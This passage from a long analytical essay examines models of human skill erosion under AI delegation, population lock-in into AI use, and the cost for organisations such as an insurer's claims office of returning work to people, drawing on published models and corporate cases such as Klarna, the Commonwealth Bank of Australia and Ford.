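Under this learning law, the cost of return keeps growing for longer and after 20 years of automation is almost three times the claims office figure, but it still has a ceiling of 13.5 years. The claim about centuries doesn't hold under any choice of calendar either. At the baseline rates, someone who starts with full skill needs at most about 2.3 times as long to regain nine tenths of it as they spent delegating, which is about 23 years after a decade of delegation.

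The calculation assumes that the learning rate, α, stays the same. A whole society could lose its last teachers and its records, which would lower α, but the equations don't include teachers or records.

### What keeps people dependent

In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, people stay dependent because they keep delegating. When their skill is near zero, the AI is always better than they are, so delegation keeps rising towards 1 and they never start the practice that would restore their skill. The same is true of the low-skill outcome in Huang and Vishnoi's model and of Krakauer's dependent state. In all three models, someone kept from using AI for long enough recovers, at least if the tool is transparent in Krakauer's sense.

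A large enough price rise can have the same effect. Huang and Vishnoi show that adding a cost to each delegated task changes behaviour exactly as a less capable AI would. For an AI of skill 0.8, whose expected error is 0.04, an added cost of 0.21 makes people treat it like an AI of skill 0.5. That would keep the person with skill 0.6, who delegates a fifth of their work, on the path to full skill. Somebody who already delegates nearly everything starts to delegate less only if the added cost is at least 0.45 at skill 0.3, 0.77 at skill 0.1, or about 0.96 near zero skill, which is almost the entire value of a perfectly done task. Dependent users therefore tolerate price rises that would have kept them from becoming dependent, and the longer they have relied on the AI, the larger the rises they tolerate.

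An employer can order its staff to work without AI instead of waiting for the price to change their minds. It loses output while they practise, as in the claims office. If the AI is less capable than the best human, staff who have practised long enough and delegate little will stay skilled by choice after the rule ends. If the AI is as capable as the best human (K = 1 in both Huang and Vishnoi's model and *The enrichment paradox*), there is no boundary to cross, and anyone who delegates even a little drifts back to full delegation. The employer then has to keep the rule in force for as long as it wants people to be able to do the work.

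## Models of whole populations and how long a temporary advantage must last

In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, a person compares their own errors with the AI's. At work, people also compare themselves with colleagues. If an assessor earns a bigger bonus with an AI assistant, her colleagues may copy her, which leaves fewer people working alone for others to copy later. Two papers from late 2026 model this process in a whole population. In both, if AI is unusually cheap or good for a while, most people can end up still using it after that advantage has gone.

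### Copying more successful colleagues

Frigerio, Caruso, Livan and Latora, in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, divide a population into people who work alone and people who use AI. Those who work alone earn their own skill, s, which is 1 for an expert. An AI user earns

b − c·x

where b is the benefit of AI-assisted work, x is the share of the population using AI, and c is the strength of crowding. The crowding term is there because AI tools tend to produce similar work, and a design or an essay is worth less when many competitors offer something like it. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use under the claims office law, except that both happen at the same rate.

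From time to time, each person looks at another person chosen at random and may copy their way of working. Copying is more likely if the other person earns more. People also switch at random at a small rate m.

The spread of AI therefore has two opposing effects. It lowers the value of working alone by reducing practice, and it lowers the value of using AI by increasing crowding. Suppose c is 0.25 and unused skill can fall to zero. As adoption rises from nobody to everybody, average skill falls from 1 to 0 and the value of AI work falls by 0.25, so the net push towards AI is 0.75. Frigerio and colleagues prove that two stable outcomes exist for some values of b if and only if this net push is greater than 8m. In their example m is 0.002, so the push only has to exceed 0.016.

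If b rises slowly in this example, most people keep working alone until it reaches about 0.925, and then adoption jumps. If b falls again, most people keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325. In between, the outcome depends on the population's history. At b = 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits moves towards AI if more than about 53 percent of people use it, and towards working alone if fewer do. (This figure is calculated from the published equations.)

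These thresholds come from a simplified version in which everyone who works alone has the population's average skill. In reality, they would be better than average because they practise more. Frigerio and colleagues therefore also simulated 4,000 people with individual skills, who changed their habits about as fast as their skills adapted. Their theory for this case puts the thresholds at 0.79 and 0.96, and the simulations roughly match. A population that had come to rely on AI would thus return to human work after a much smaller fall in AI's benefit than in the simplified version. If people keep the same habits for long enough, the two outcomes merge into one, and the population's history no longer affects where it ends up.

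Preserving some skill during AI use has a similar effect. According to the paper's formula, the two outcomes merge in the individual-skill example if AI users always keep at least 47 percent of an expert's skill. More varied AI output makes a return harder because it reduces crowding. Cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely changes the adoption threshold, from 0.96 to 0.95.

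### When holdouts can bring a population back

Lambiotte removes crowding and random switching to isolate the effect of skill erosion. A population of experts then adopts AI only if b is greater than 1, meaning that AI-assisted work has a higher payoff than expert work. How fast skills erode does not affect this threshold, because people compare current payoffs and ignore the skill they will lose.

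Returning to human work is harder. Suppose everybody uses AI and has lost their skill, and then one person starts working alone. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout earns almost nothing at first and improves with practice, but may go back to AI at any time. Anyone who copies the holdout also starts with almost no skill. Human work spreads only if each holdout persuades, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds b.

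Lambiotte's unit of time, called a round here, is the average time between one person's decisions about whether to use AI. By default, skills erode and recover at a rate of 0.2 per round. If b, the value of AI-assisted work relative to expert work, is 0.6, a holdout lasts about 1.6 rounds, has an average skill of 0.26 and persuades only 0.57 others, so the holdouts die out. (These three figures are calculated from Lambiotte's equations.) Each holdout persuades one other on average at b = 0.32, so a dependent population returns to human work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about a third of expert work. In simulations with 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a return disappeared between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

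The 0.32 is close to Frigerio and colleagues' 0.325 only by coincidence. Their lower figure comes mostly from crowding, which makes AI less valuable when everyone uses it, and the rest comes from random switching. With crowding of 0.25, the return threshold in Lambiotte's model would be 0.57.

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn, rising from 0.32 to 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. It doesn't depend on how fast they forget, because the holdouts have already lost all their skill. Faster forgetting instead reduces the number of AI users needed to make a population dependent in the first place, because people who return from AI have less skill left.

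How often people reconsider matters as much as how fast they relearn. At the claims office's relearning rate of 0.5 a year, the default setting in Lambiotte's model has people reconsider 2.5 times a year. If they reconsidered every week, the threshold would fall to about 0.02, so they would return to human work only if AI were nearly worthless. Holdouts would give up within weeks, but they need months to reach a useful level of skill. When people switch this often, everyone has nearly the same skill, and the model behaves like those that track only a population's average, such as the one in *The enrichment paradox*.

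### Who holds the remaining skill

Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end in opposite states. Lambiotte shows this with simulations that start with 70 percent of people using AI and b at 0.6. Each person begins as either an expert or a complete novice, and the average skill is 0.6.

Out of every 100 people, 60 are therefore experts, and the outcome depends on where they are. If all 30 people who work alone are experts, and so are 30 of the 70 AI users, the population returns to human work. If only 12 of the people who work alone are experts, and 48 of the AI users are, everyone ends up using AI. The turning point is at about 20 or 21 experts among the 30 people who work alone, according to the boundary Lambiotte fitted to the simulations:

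p_H = 1.13 − 0.80·p_A

Here p_H is the share of non-users who must be experts for the population to return, and p_A is the share of AI users who are experts. If p_A rises by 0.1, p_H can be 0.08 lower. With 70 AI users and 30 non-users, seven extra experts among the AI users make up for losing 2.4 experts among the non-users. A non-user's skill therefore counts about 2.9 times as much as an AI user's.

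Two things explain the difference. People can see how well a skilled non-user is doing and copy them, but an AI user's skill doesn't affect their earnings, so nobody notices it. The AI user's skill also fades until they go back to working alone, while the non-user keeps practising.

Whether the population returns also depends on how skill is spread among non-users. People with little skill gain most from AI, so they tend to adopt it first, which raises the average skill of the remaining non-users. When half of the AI users are experts, the population returns if the non-users' average skill is above about 0.75 when each non-user is either an expert or a novice, or above about 0.79 when they all have the same skill.

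Lambiotte also tested how well different measures predict the outcome. In the simulations that started with 70 percent adoption, always guessing the more common outcome was correct 71 percent of the time. Predictions from average skill were correct 86 percent of the time, and predictions from equations that track each group's average skill and the spread of skill among non-users were correct 97 percent of the time.

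An insurer that lets its assessors choose whether to use AI would therefore learn little from their average score on a skills test. If its best assessors were the first to adopt AI, the average could be high even though most of the skill belonged to people who no longer practised. The insurer would need the scores of the assessors who still work without AI.

### The temporary-advantage experiment

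To study a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, Lambiotte restores some random switching. In 2 percent of reconsiderations, people choose a way of working at random, which represents newcomers, curiosity or a tool that is briefly unavailable. Two stable outcomes then exist only when b is between 0.48 and 0.82. The random switching makes both adoption and return easier.

The experiment starts at b = 0.6 with few people using AI. Lambiotte raises b to 1.2 for D rounds and then returns it to 0.6. A run counts as locked in if more than half of the 10,000 simulated people still use AI 400 rounds later. In 20 runs for each duration, none locked in when D was 15, 30 percent did when D was 16, and all did when D was 17 or more.

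The critical duration is the length at which half of the runs lock in, here about 16 rounds. If people reconsider weekly, that is about four months. Across different erosion rates, it is approximately

9.1 + 1.4·λR/λA

rounds, where λR is the rate at which people reconsider and λA is the erosion rate. The second term is the time that skills take to fade. The constant probably reflects the time that AI takes to spread from a small minority, although Lambiotte notes that the fitted formula can't separate the two effects.

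The table shows how the erosion rate changes the results with relearning fixed at 0.2 a round. The return threshold and the two columns after it come from the model without random switching. The tipping point is for b = 0.6, and the relative value of skill is for a population in which 70 percent of people use AI at the start.

| Erosion rate per round | Return threshold for b | AI users at the tipping point | Value of an AI user's skill relative to a non-user's | Critical duration |
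|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 71% | 0.4 | 21 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 59% | 0.3 | 16 rounds |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 48% | 0.2 | 13 rounds |

Lambiotte suggests that tools which keep their users mentally engaged would slow erosion. Such tools would give a population more time before a temporary advantage locked it in, but wouldn't help it return afterwards. Training people who go back to working alone would help it return, because training raises the relearning rate.

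The four-month figure depends on a very fast loss of skill. At 0.2 a week, people lose half of an unused skill in about three and a half weeks. This takes 2.3 years in the claims office and, for accuracy, about six and a half months in the largest meta-analysis of procedural skills. Lambiotte's formula gives a critical duration of about eight years with the claims office rates and people who reconsider 2.5 times a year. This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. The simulations don't cover people who reconsider weekly but forget over several years, which may be the most realistic combination.

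The critical duration also depends on how often people choose at random. If they do so in only 0.5 percent of reconsiderations, it rises from 16 to about 24 rounds, because fewer people use AI when the advantage begins and adoption takes longer to spread.

In a second experiment, Lambiotte raised b gradually from 0.1 to 1.2, held it there and lowered it again. When the rise took about 3,700 rounds, adoption reached half the population at b = 0.86 and fell below half at b = 0.45. When the rise took only 110 rounds, or about two years if people reconsider weekly, adoption reached half at 1.11 and fell below half at 0.19. If AI prices change quickly, a population might therefore keep relying on AI for some time after its benefit has fallen below the level at which people would eventually leave it.

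### How much depends on imitation

People in both models are short-sighted, because they look at what a colleague earns now without considering what they would earn themselves after switching. An AI user who stops using AI to copy a highly skilled colleague immediately earns only what their own faded skill brings in, and may soon go back to AI.

The window formula assumes that people plan ahead. At the claims office rates, it implies that a person should leave AI whenever b is below 0.83, however long they have used it. A population of imitators who reconsider 2.5 times a year returns only when b is below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 0.83, the population keeps using AI because people copy each other, even though relearning would be worthwhile.

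People in Lambiotte's model also sometimes copy those who earn less. A fully skilled person who earns 1 and meets an AI user who earns 0.6 still copies the AI user 34 percent of the time, so even successful holdouts don't last long. To check whether the results depend on this, Lambiotte simulated people who copy only those who earn more. Two stable outcomes remained, although the range of b in which they exist shrank from 0.24 to 0.20 in an example with crowding. A lasting core of highly skilled non-users also formed, because people who earn more than AI users no longer copy them. An organisation with such a core would have teachers if it wanted to return the work to people.

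The models assume that people differ only in their histories, so everyone learns at the same speed and is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real holdouts might work together in a team, where they would copy one another and have time to recover their skill. Former experts would also relearn faster than newcomers learn. Neither paper simulates these differences, but both list social networks and varied individuals among the possible extensions.

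In the model, AI-assisted work is also worth the same whoever does it. If experts get more out of AI than novices do, losing skill makes AI less rewarding too, which weakens the trap. In Lambiotte's example with crowding, the width of the range of b with two stable outcomes shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 when a fully skilled person gains 0.4 more from AI than an unskilled one. Experts probably do get more out of AI when checking its decisions on disputed claims, whereas accepting a routine decision needs little skill.

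### Missing measurements

Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data, and Frigerio and colleagues present their predictions as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts. Some of the data needed to calibrate such models don't exist yet. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that studies of AI use mostly measure immediate performance and short-term retention. They describe irreversible cognitive decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question. One of the longer studies they review, by Kosmyna and colleagues, followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. People who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards. This is not enough evidence to estimate a yearly erosion rate.

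The most useful missing number is the ratio of two periods, which Frigerio and colleagues write as

ρ = 0.69·τ / t½

where τ measures how long people stick to a way of working and t½ is the time in which they lose half of an unused skill. A high ratio makes a return easier but divides the population into experts and people who depend on AI. With a low ratio, skills are more equal, but the population is more likely to get stuck. Records of AI use could supply τ, and tests of unaided skill could supply t½. If t½ is six and a half months and τ is one month, ρ is about 0.1, which is a quarter of Lambiotte's default.

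Agreement between models can't replace these measurements. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) treats AI use as an infection that passes between people and can leave them persistently dependent. It also predicts tipping points and lock-in, and suggests reducing transmission and making recovery easier. But like the other two models, it assumes that AI use spreads socially and that adoption reinforces itself. The results show what follows if those assumptions hold, but they aren't independent evidence that they do.

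### Critical duration and a single organisation

The critical duration starts when AI becomes more attractive, while only a few people use it, and includes the time others take to copy them. It therefore doesn't measure how long an organisation can safely automate a task. An insurer that gives all its claims to AI on one day skips the copying stage, so T starts that day for all its assessors and they begin losing skill immediately.

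Lock-in also describes people's choices without measuring how hard it would be to change them. As in the single-user models, a locked-in population could return if an employer or regulator required people to practise. Lambiotte's model leaves out retirements, lost records and redesigned workflows, which may be what prevents an insurer from returning.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If b is 0.6, lost skill alone never closes the insurer's window, but a population of imitators with the same learning and forgetting rates locks in after about eight years of temporary advantage. If b is 0.9, the insurer's window closes after about three years. At that value, Lambiotte's population, in which 2 percent of choices are random, adopts AI without any temporary advantage, so it has no critical duration.

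## Estimating how long cheap reversal lasts

How long reversal stays cheap depends on rates that nobody has measured for claims assessors. An insurer could borrow a forgetting rate from studies of other skills, look at companies that have already taken work back from AI, or temporarily switch off its own system and time how long its people take to recover. Borrowing a rate costs nothing, but the estimates range from less than a year to almost four decades.

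### Forgetting rates from a single measurement

*The enrichment paradox* takes four studies of people who relied on a machine and works out a forgetting rate for each:

rate = −ln(1 − loss) / time

Here "loss" is the share of skill that people lost and "time" is how long they had relied on the machine. For the endoscopists, whose detection rate fell by 21 percent in 12 weeks, the rate of loss is 0.236/12, or about 0.02 a week. Dividing 0.693 by the rate of loss gives the half-life, the time it takes to lose half the skill.

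| People studied | Loss | Time | Fitted rate | Half-life | Window for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an unrestricted chatbot | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions | none calculated |
| Endoscopists with AI assistance | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks | 0.9 years |
| Users of satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 70 months | 7.7 years |
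| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years | 38 years |

The last two columns are illustrative calculations. The window, T*, is the time after which retraining people costs more than returning the work to them is worth. It is calculated for an AI system whose work is worth 90 percent of an expert's, using the claims office's relearning and discount rates. There is no window for the students because study sessions can't be converted into years.

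The endoscopists' rate is 43 times the pilots' when both are in the same unit. The paper reports a factor of about 25 and attributes it to real differences between skills, but it gets that figure by dividing a rate per session by a rate per month.

Each rate comes from one measurement, which the paper acknowledges leaves "zero degrees of freedom". Any type of forgetting curve that starts at full skill can be fitted to a single later point, so the data can't show which curve is right. For satellite navigation, an exponential curve fitted to a 30 percent loss after three years reaches half skill after 5.8 years. The power law (1 + T)^(−a), fitted to the same point, takes 13.8 years.

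The losses in the table may also overstate how much skill people lost. The students' 17 percent is a gap between them and a control group, so it probably reflects learning less rather than forgetting. The endoscopists' drop may be partly due to differences between the patients examined before and after AI arrived. If those differences explain half the drop, the half-life rises from 35 weeks to 75.

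For navigation, the paper starts from a correlation of −0.68 between device use and spatial memory, and calls this consistent with a decline of about 30 percent. But a correlation measures how closely two things move together, so it can't be converted into a percentage of skill lost.

In a simulator, 38 percent of the pilots failed basic tasks that tested their situational awareness. The paper treats this as a 38 percent loss of skill, because the pilots had once mastered the tasks, but a failure rate doesn't measure how far their skill fell. If every pilot slipped from 85 points to 79 on a test with a pass mark of 80, all of them would fail after losing 7 percent of their score. The 240 months is also only a rough figure for the length of a career spent using the autopilot.

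Even a correct figure for the loss would not give λA, because the fitted rate depends on both how fast people forget and how much of the work they delegated. If the endoscopists used AI in half of their examinations, a doctor who had stopped examining patients altogether would forget at twice the fitted rate, with a half-life of about 18 weeks.

### No measurement of relearning

Whether the window ever closes depends on the relearning rate λH, and none of the four cases includes a measurement of it. The paper sets the rate at 1.0 in all four, but this has no effect on the result because the fitting formula has no learning term. The rate has a large effect in the paper's full equations. A calculation from those equations shows that doctors who relearned at 1.0 a week could lose a fifth of their skill only by using AI in more than 90 percent of examinations. The paper's own simulations use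 0.05.

The paper estimates a learning rate of 0.013 from mathematics scores in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. It fits its forgetting equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and reports that three parameters account for 94.6 percent of the variation. Because it has no data on how much mathematics pupils delegated to machines, it uses the share of each country's population that was online, though many people go online without delegating any mathematics.

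The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries differ from one another much more than any of them changed over the period. A model that started each country at its own first score would explain most of the variation without any forgetting. The OECD average fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, which supports the paper's argument that scores were falling before the pandemic, but it fell by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, when many schools closed. The paper acknowledges that these data can't establish a cause. They also don't show how fast someone relearns a skill, because no country took its pupils offline and tested them again.

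### A curve through the meta-analysis

Krakauer fits a curve to a broader source, the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. In his fit, skill loss is fast at first and then levels off, with half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. At a 48-day half-life, the insurer's window would last about two months.

Krakauer's half-life measures how quickly people reach their eventual loss, not how quickly they lose all their skill, so that reading would be a mistake. The eventual loss is about 1.4 standard deviations, and someone who loses that much can still be far better than a beginner. The insurer would need to know what share of an expert's skill remains when the curve levels off, which can't be worked out from the meta-analysis.

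The curve also fits the underlying results poorly. Krakauer fitted it to the published summary of the trend, not to the 189 separate results. With a half-life of 48 days, people would lose 0.14 standard deviations in a week, about a tenth of the eventual loss. Arthur and colleagues found a loss about seven times as large after gaps of a week or less.

### Averages that hide sudden losses

All of these estimates describe groups. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* argues that a group's average can fall smoothly even if each person loses the skill suddenly, because people reach their limits at different times.

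Suppose each of the 100 former assessors keeps all of their skill until a certain day and then loses it at once, and that these days are spread evenly from the end of the first year to the end of the ninth. Average skill would fall in a straight line over that period, by 12.5 percentage points a year, and reach 50 percent at year five. At that point 50 people could start work the next day and 50 would need a full course, though the insurer might take the average to mean that everyone needs some retraining. The insurer would also have missed 50 separate deadlines for bringing people back without retraining, and the average would not show any of those dates.

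The paper therefore recommends testing the same people repeatedly without AI and looking for a break in each person's results. A strictly linear decline would, according to the paper, disprove its prediction of a sudden loss. But the usual forgetting curves, such as exponential forgetting, aren't linear either, so a researcher should compare the prediction with a decline that is fastest at the start and then slows down.

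### Companies that took work back

Companies that have already returned work to people seem to offer a more direct estimate, since R(T) is what they paid to do so. The best-known is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again.

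Klarna returned very little work to people. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had taken on two freelance agents and was piloting a scheme in which people chose their own hours, with pay starting at 400 Swedish krona (about $41). A spokesperson said that Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that it was outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, whom Siemiatkowski hoped to replace with the new scheme.

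Six months later the AI was doing more. According to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski said it did the work of over 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. He added that he did not think hiring was the right approach at the time. Klarna had relied heavily on the assistant for little more than a year and could still call on thousands of trained agents, so its experience can't be used to estimate R(T) for an organisation whose people have stopped doing the work.

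In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI "voice bot" that sorts incoming calls. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, reports that the bank reversed the decision after a three-week review, before the staff had left. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised. The 45 people could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy.

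The accounts from August 2025 describe people who could continue in their current roles, so T was close to zero. Later accounts made the episode sound like a longer experiment. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* says that the bank laid off more than 40 people, replaced them with the bot and then reversed the cuts. The closest thing to a reversal cost is in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, which says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union was in a dispute at the time with the bank, which had claimed that the bot was reducing calls.

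In June 2026 Ford disclosed that it had recruited or promoted 350 experienced engineers since about 2023, after its AI quality-control tools disappointed. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that some were former employees and others came from suppliers, and that Ford has not said it dismissed all 350 because of AI. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) goes further, saying that Ford had let go the veterans who used to do this work and put 350 of them back in June.

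On either account, Ford took several years to notice the problem and rebuild the team, which it could do because suppliers still employed people with the right experience. Thubron adds that the engineers' know-how was often undocumented, so it was missing from the AI's training data. The makers of Fogbank had the same problem with their records. In 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years. This is consistent with a successful return, though a company spokesperson credited AI combined with the engineers' expertise. These accounts don't give the cost of rebuilding the team.

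Ivanova reports that McDonald's tested AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years before giving up. The length of the test didn't make it hard to return the work to people, because staff at other restaurants had taken orders throughout and new employees can learn the job quickly.

The US Navy had the longest gap. Its academy at Annapolis dropped its full course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 1998. It brought back basic lessons in the 2015–16 academic year because of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite positioning. After 17 years the Navy could still find teachers and textbooks, partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. But the Navy restored only a few lessons on the principles, and officers need long practice to fix their position reliably on a moving deck in bad weather.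 The case suggests that an introductory course is easy to restore when another institution has kept teaching it, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to restore the old standard.

### Why returns that happen look cheap

In these cases, either people were still doing the work somewhere or the organisation accepted a low standard. This is expected, because organisations mostly return work to people when it is cheap to do so. Those that would face a high cost keep the AI, buy a different system or stop offering the service, so they don't appear among the reported returns.

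This selection can distort the shape of the cost curve as well as its level. Suppose many insurers have automated, and each would gain $15 million from having its assessors back. Their reversal costs are spread evenly between half and one and a half times the average. An insurer returns the work to people only if reversal would cost it $15 million or less.

| Average reversal cost, all insurers | Share that return the work | Average cost among those that do |
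|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $10 million |
| $20 million | 25% | $12.5 million |
| $25 million | 10% | $13.8 million |

With these illustrative figures, the true average rises by $15 million, but the average that a researcher could observe rises by less than $4 million and can never exceed $15 million. A researcher who plotted these returns against T would conclude that the cost levels off, even if it were rising steeply or had become infinite for most insurers. Observed returns therefore can't show whether the cost has a ceiling, which is what the insurer most needs to know.

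Timing adds another bias. A company whose AI works badly usually discovers this within months, while its former staff are still available. The returns reported in the news therefore happen mostly at low T, where the cost is low under any theory.

Surveys have the same weakness. IBTimes UK reports that 32 percent of 2,000 US hiring managers questioned for the staffing firm Robert Half said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of these, 40 percent cited institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 38 percent an unexpected need for human oversight, and 35 percent disappointing productivity gains. The answers suggest that lost knowledge is a common problem, but they don't include how long each role had been gone or what it cost to fill.

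Employers that regret automating but haven't reversed it would be more useful to study. Thubron cites a report by the software firm Orgvue in which 39 percent of business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI and 55 percent admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies. Asking those who never rehired to estimate what it would cost would fill in part of the missing data, although estimates from people who haven't tried are likely to be too low.

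### Cyberattacks and drills

A cyberattack removes the selection problem, because it forces an organisation back to manual work whether or not the organisation expects the return to be easy. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service, and hospitals across the country went back to paper. In May 2024 an attack on Ascension, a large American hospital chain, cut its staff off from electronic patient records for several weeks.

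Hospitals offer a natural test because they gave up paper at different times. When an outage forces hospitals back to paper, a researcher could compare those that had used electronic records for three years with those that had used them for fifteen. For each day of the outage, the researcher would record how long laboratory results took, how many operations each hospital postponed and how many patients it turned away. If staff relearned the paper process quickly, the delays would shrink each week. If years of electronic records had made the process harder to recover, the delays would be longer and shrink more slowly in hospitals that had gone digital earlier.

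The insurer could learn only a limited amount from this. Doctors and nurses were treating patients every day until the attack, so they had lost practice in keeping paper records but not in medicine. Younger staff may never have kept paper records. The outage also ends when the computers come back, so it tests an emergency fallback rather than a full return. Attackers may also succeed more often against hospitals that run their computers badly, and those hospitals may have neglected their outage plans too.

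In an emergency, people have no time to relearn a skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* notes that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but that a pilot or a doctor has to perform at the moment the system fails. The paper proposes that staff regularly spend periods working without AI, and that organisations treat the results as a measure of readiness, as they do with equipment checks.

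An insurer could run such a drill by giving a random sample of new claims to people each month, with the AI switched off. It would learn how well they could cope at first, but very little about how fast they would recover. At a relearning rate of 0.5 a year, a four-week drill closes less than 4 percent of the gap between them and an expert, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in the difficulty of the claims. Six months would close 22 percent, or 39 percent if former assessors relearn twice as fast as recruits learn. Measuring the relearning rate would therefore take a drill lasting months, and the insurer would have to pay for the output it loses in that time.

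Drills also give staff practice, which changes the skill being measured. *The enrichment paradox* simulates people who use an AI system nearly as good as an expert. With an AI that never fails, average skill settles at 0.127. If the AI is unavailable 5 percent of the time, it settles at 0.16, and at 25 percent it settles at 0.346. On these numbers, an insurer could drill its staff one day a month without greatly affecting the result, but with weekly drills they would no longer be out of practice. A simple remedy is to drill a different group each time.

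Where people still share the work with AI, the insurer can test them more cheaply. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes a system that requires doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Each case adds to a record of the doctor's independent judgement, so a decline would show up without anyone switching off the AI. This would not work at an insurer whose staff no longer see any claims, because they would have no judgements to record.

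### RAND's proposal to benchmark reversibility

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity". This means assessing whether they have kept the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation needed to restore human decision-making.

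Moon and Boudreaux's own measures address the related question of who has the power to decide. Their model treats an organisation as a set of coalitions, or groups whose agreement settles a decision. It tracks the size of the smallest such groups and how many of their members are human. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

An insurer could score well on these measures and still be unable to return claims assessment to people. For 20 years, its human directors could keep full authority to cancel the AI contract, and the coalition that decides would stay entirely human, while the last person who could teach claims assessment retired. Authority to cancel doesn't guarantee the ability to take the work back, so a benchmark of reversibility has to include an actual attempt to restore some of the work. The results should include the standard reached, the time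 taken and the money spent, as the definition of R(T) requires.

### A study that times restoration

Such an attempt could also distinguish between two accounts of the cost. In the first, R(T) levels off because a former assessor can't be harder to train than a recruit. In the second, after some point the organisation can't restore the work in time, however much it spends. The following design, again for claims assessors, separates the two accounts. Its predictions are illustrative calculations.

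The study would begin with individuals. Insurers' former assessors stopped at different times, so the study wouldn't have to wait ten years for people to forget. Researchers would invite everyone who left the work one, two, five or ten years ago, along with recruits who had never done it, and pay them well enough that most accept. All of them would train on closed claims with known outcomes and take a weekly test on claims they hadn't seen.

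Six months of practice would be enough to tell the main learning laws apart. If ten of the time units in *The enrichment paradox* make a year, both its model and the claims office model predict that someone who has been away for ten years starts at about 5 percent of their old skill. After six months of practice, the claims office model predicts 26 percent, while the paper's law, under which beginners learn slowly, predicts 7 percent. For someone who has been away for five years, the claims office model predicts 40 percent and the paper's law 27 percent. If former assessors scored well above recruits who had the same starting score, both laws would be wrong, because neither allows people to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

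The weekly tests would also show whether each person recovers gradually or suddenly. To find out whether people lose the skill gradually or suddenly, researchers would need to follow them from when they stop doing the work and test each of them a few times a year. Because those tests are also practice, some people should take only one, at a random date. Comparing their scores with those of people tested regularly would show how much skill the testing preserved.

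Forgetting alone doesn't produce a deadline, though, so the study must also examine the loss of teachers. Researchers could imitate 20 years of turnover by randomly assigning recruits to classes with one former assessor for every nine recruits, one for every 18, or none. If recruits without a teacher learn half as fast as those with one for every nine, they will reach about 12 percent of an expert's skill after six months, compared with 22 percent. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, about 16 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference if the scores were independent. The study would need more people because a good teacher raises the scores of the whole class.

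The classes without a teacher should continue well beyond six months. If their scores keep rising, losing the last teachers will make returning the work to people slower and more expensive, but still possible. If the scores stop rising below the required standard, the insurer's deadline for returning the work is when the last teachers leave.

Records and workflows need to be tested on whole offices. An insurer with 12 regional offices could randomly assign three to restore human assessment after one year of automation, three after two, three after four and three after eight. Each office would keep human assessment for a year, handle its normal number of claims with its own forms and software, and log every expense by component. Setting the dates at random in advance would prevent offices from returning early because it happens to be cheap or avoiding the return because it has become expensive.

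An office that does not meet the standard within the year must stay in the results as a failure at that duration, because dropping it would bring back the selection problem. If the cost levels off, offices that return after eight years will spend about as much as those that return after four, and most of both groups will succeed. If there is a deadline, the share that succeed will fall sharply between two of the dates, however much the insurer spends. Three offices per date can show a sharp fall but not a gradual rise in cost, which would need a study across many insurers.

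The insurer would also have to keep its AI system running alongside each restored office to protect customers from learners' mistakes. This makes the test easier than a real return, in which the AI might be gone. If assessors saw the AI's decision only after recording their own, its help would not affect their scores.

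## Whether to pay to keep the return possible

An insurer that knows the cost of return will rise can take the work back early, pay to keep some assessors in practice, or do nothing. Doing nothing can be sensible, for reasons economists worked out long before AI by studying firms that enter and leave markets.

### Why a firm may neither switch nor return

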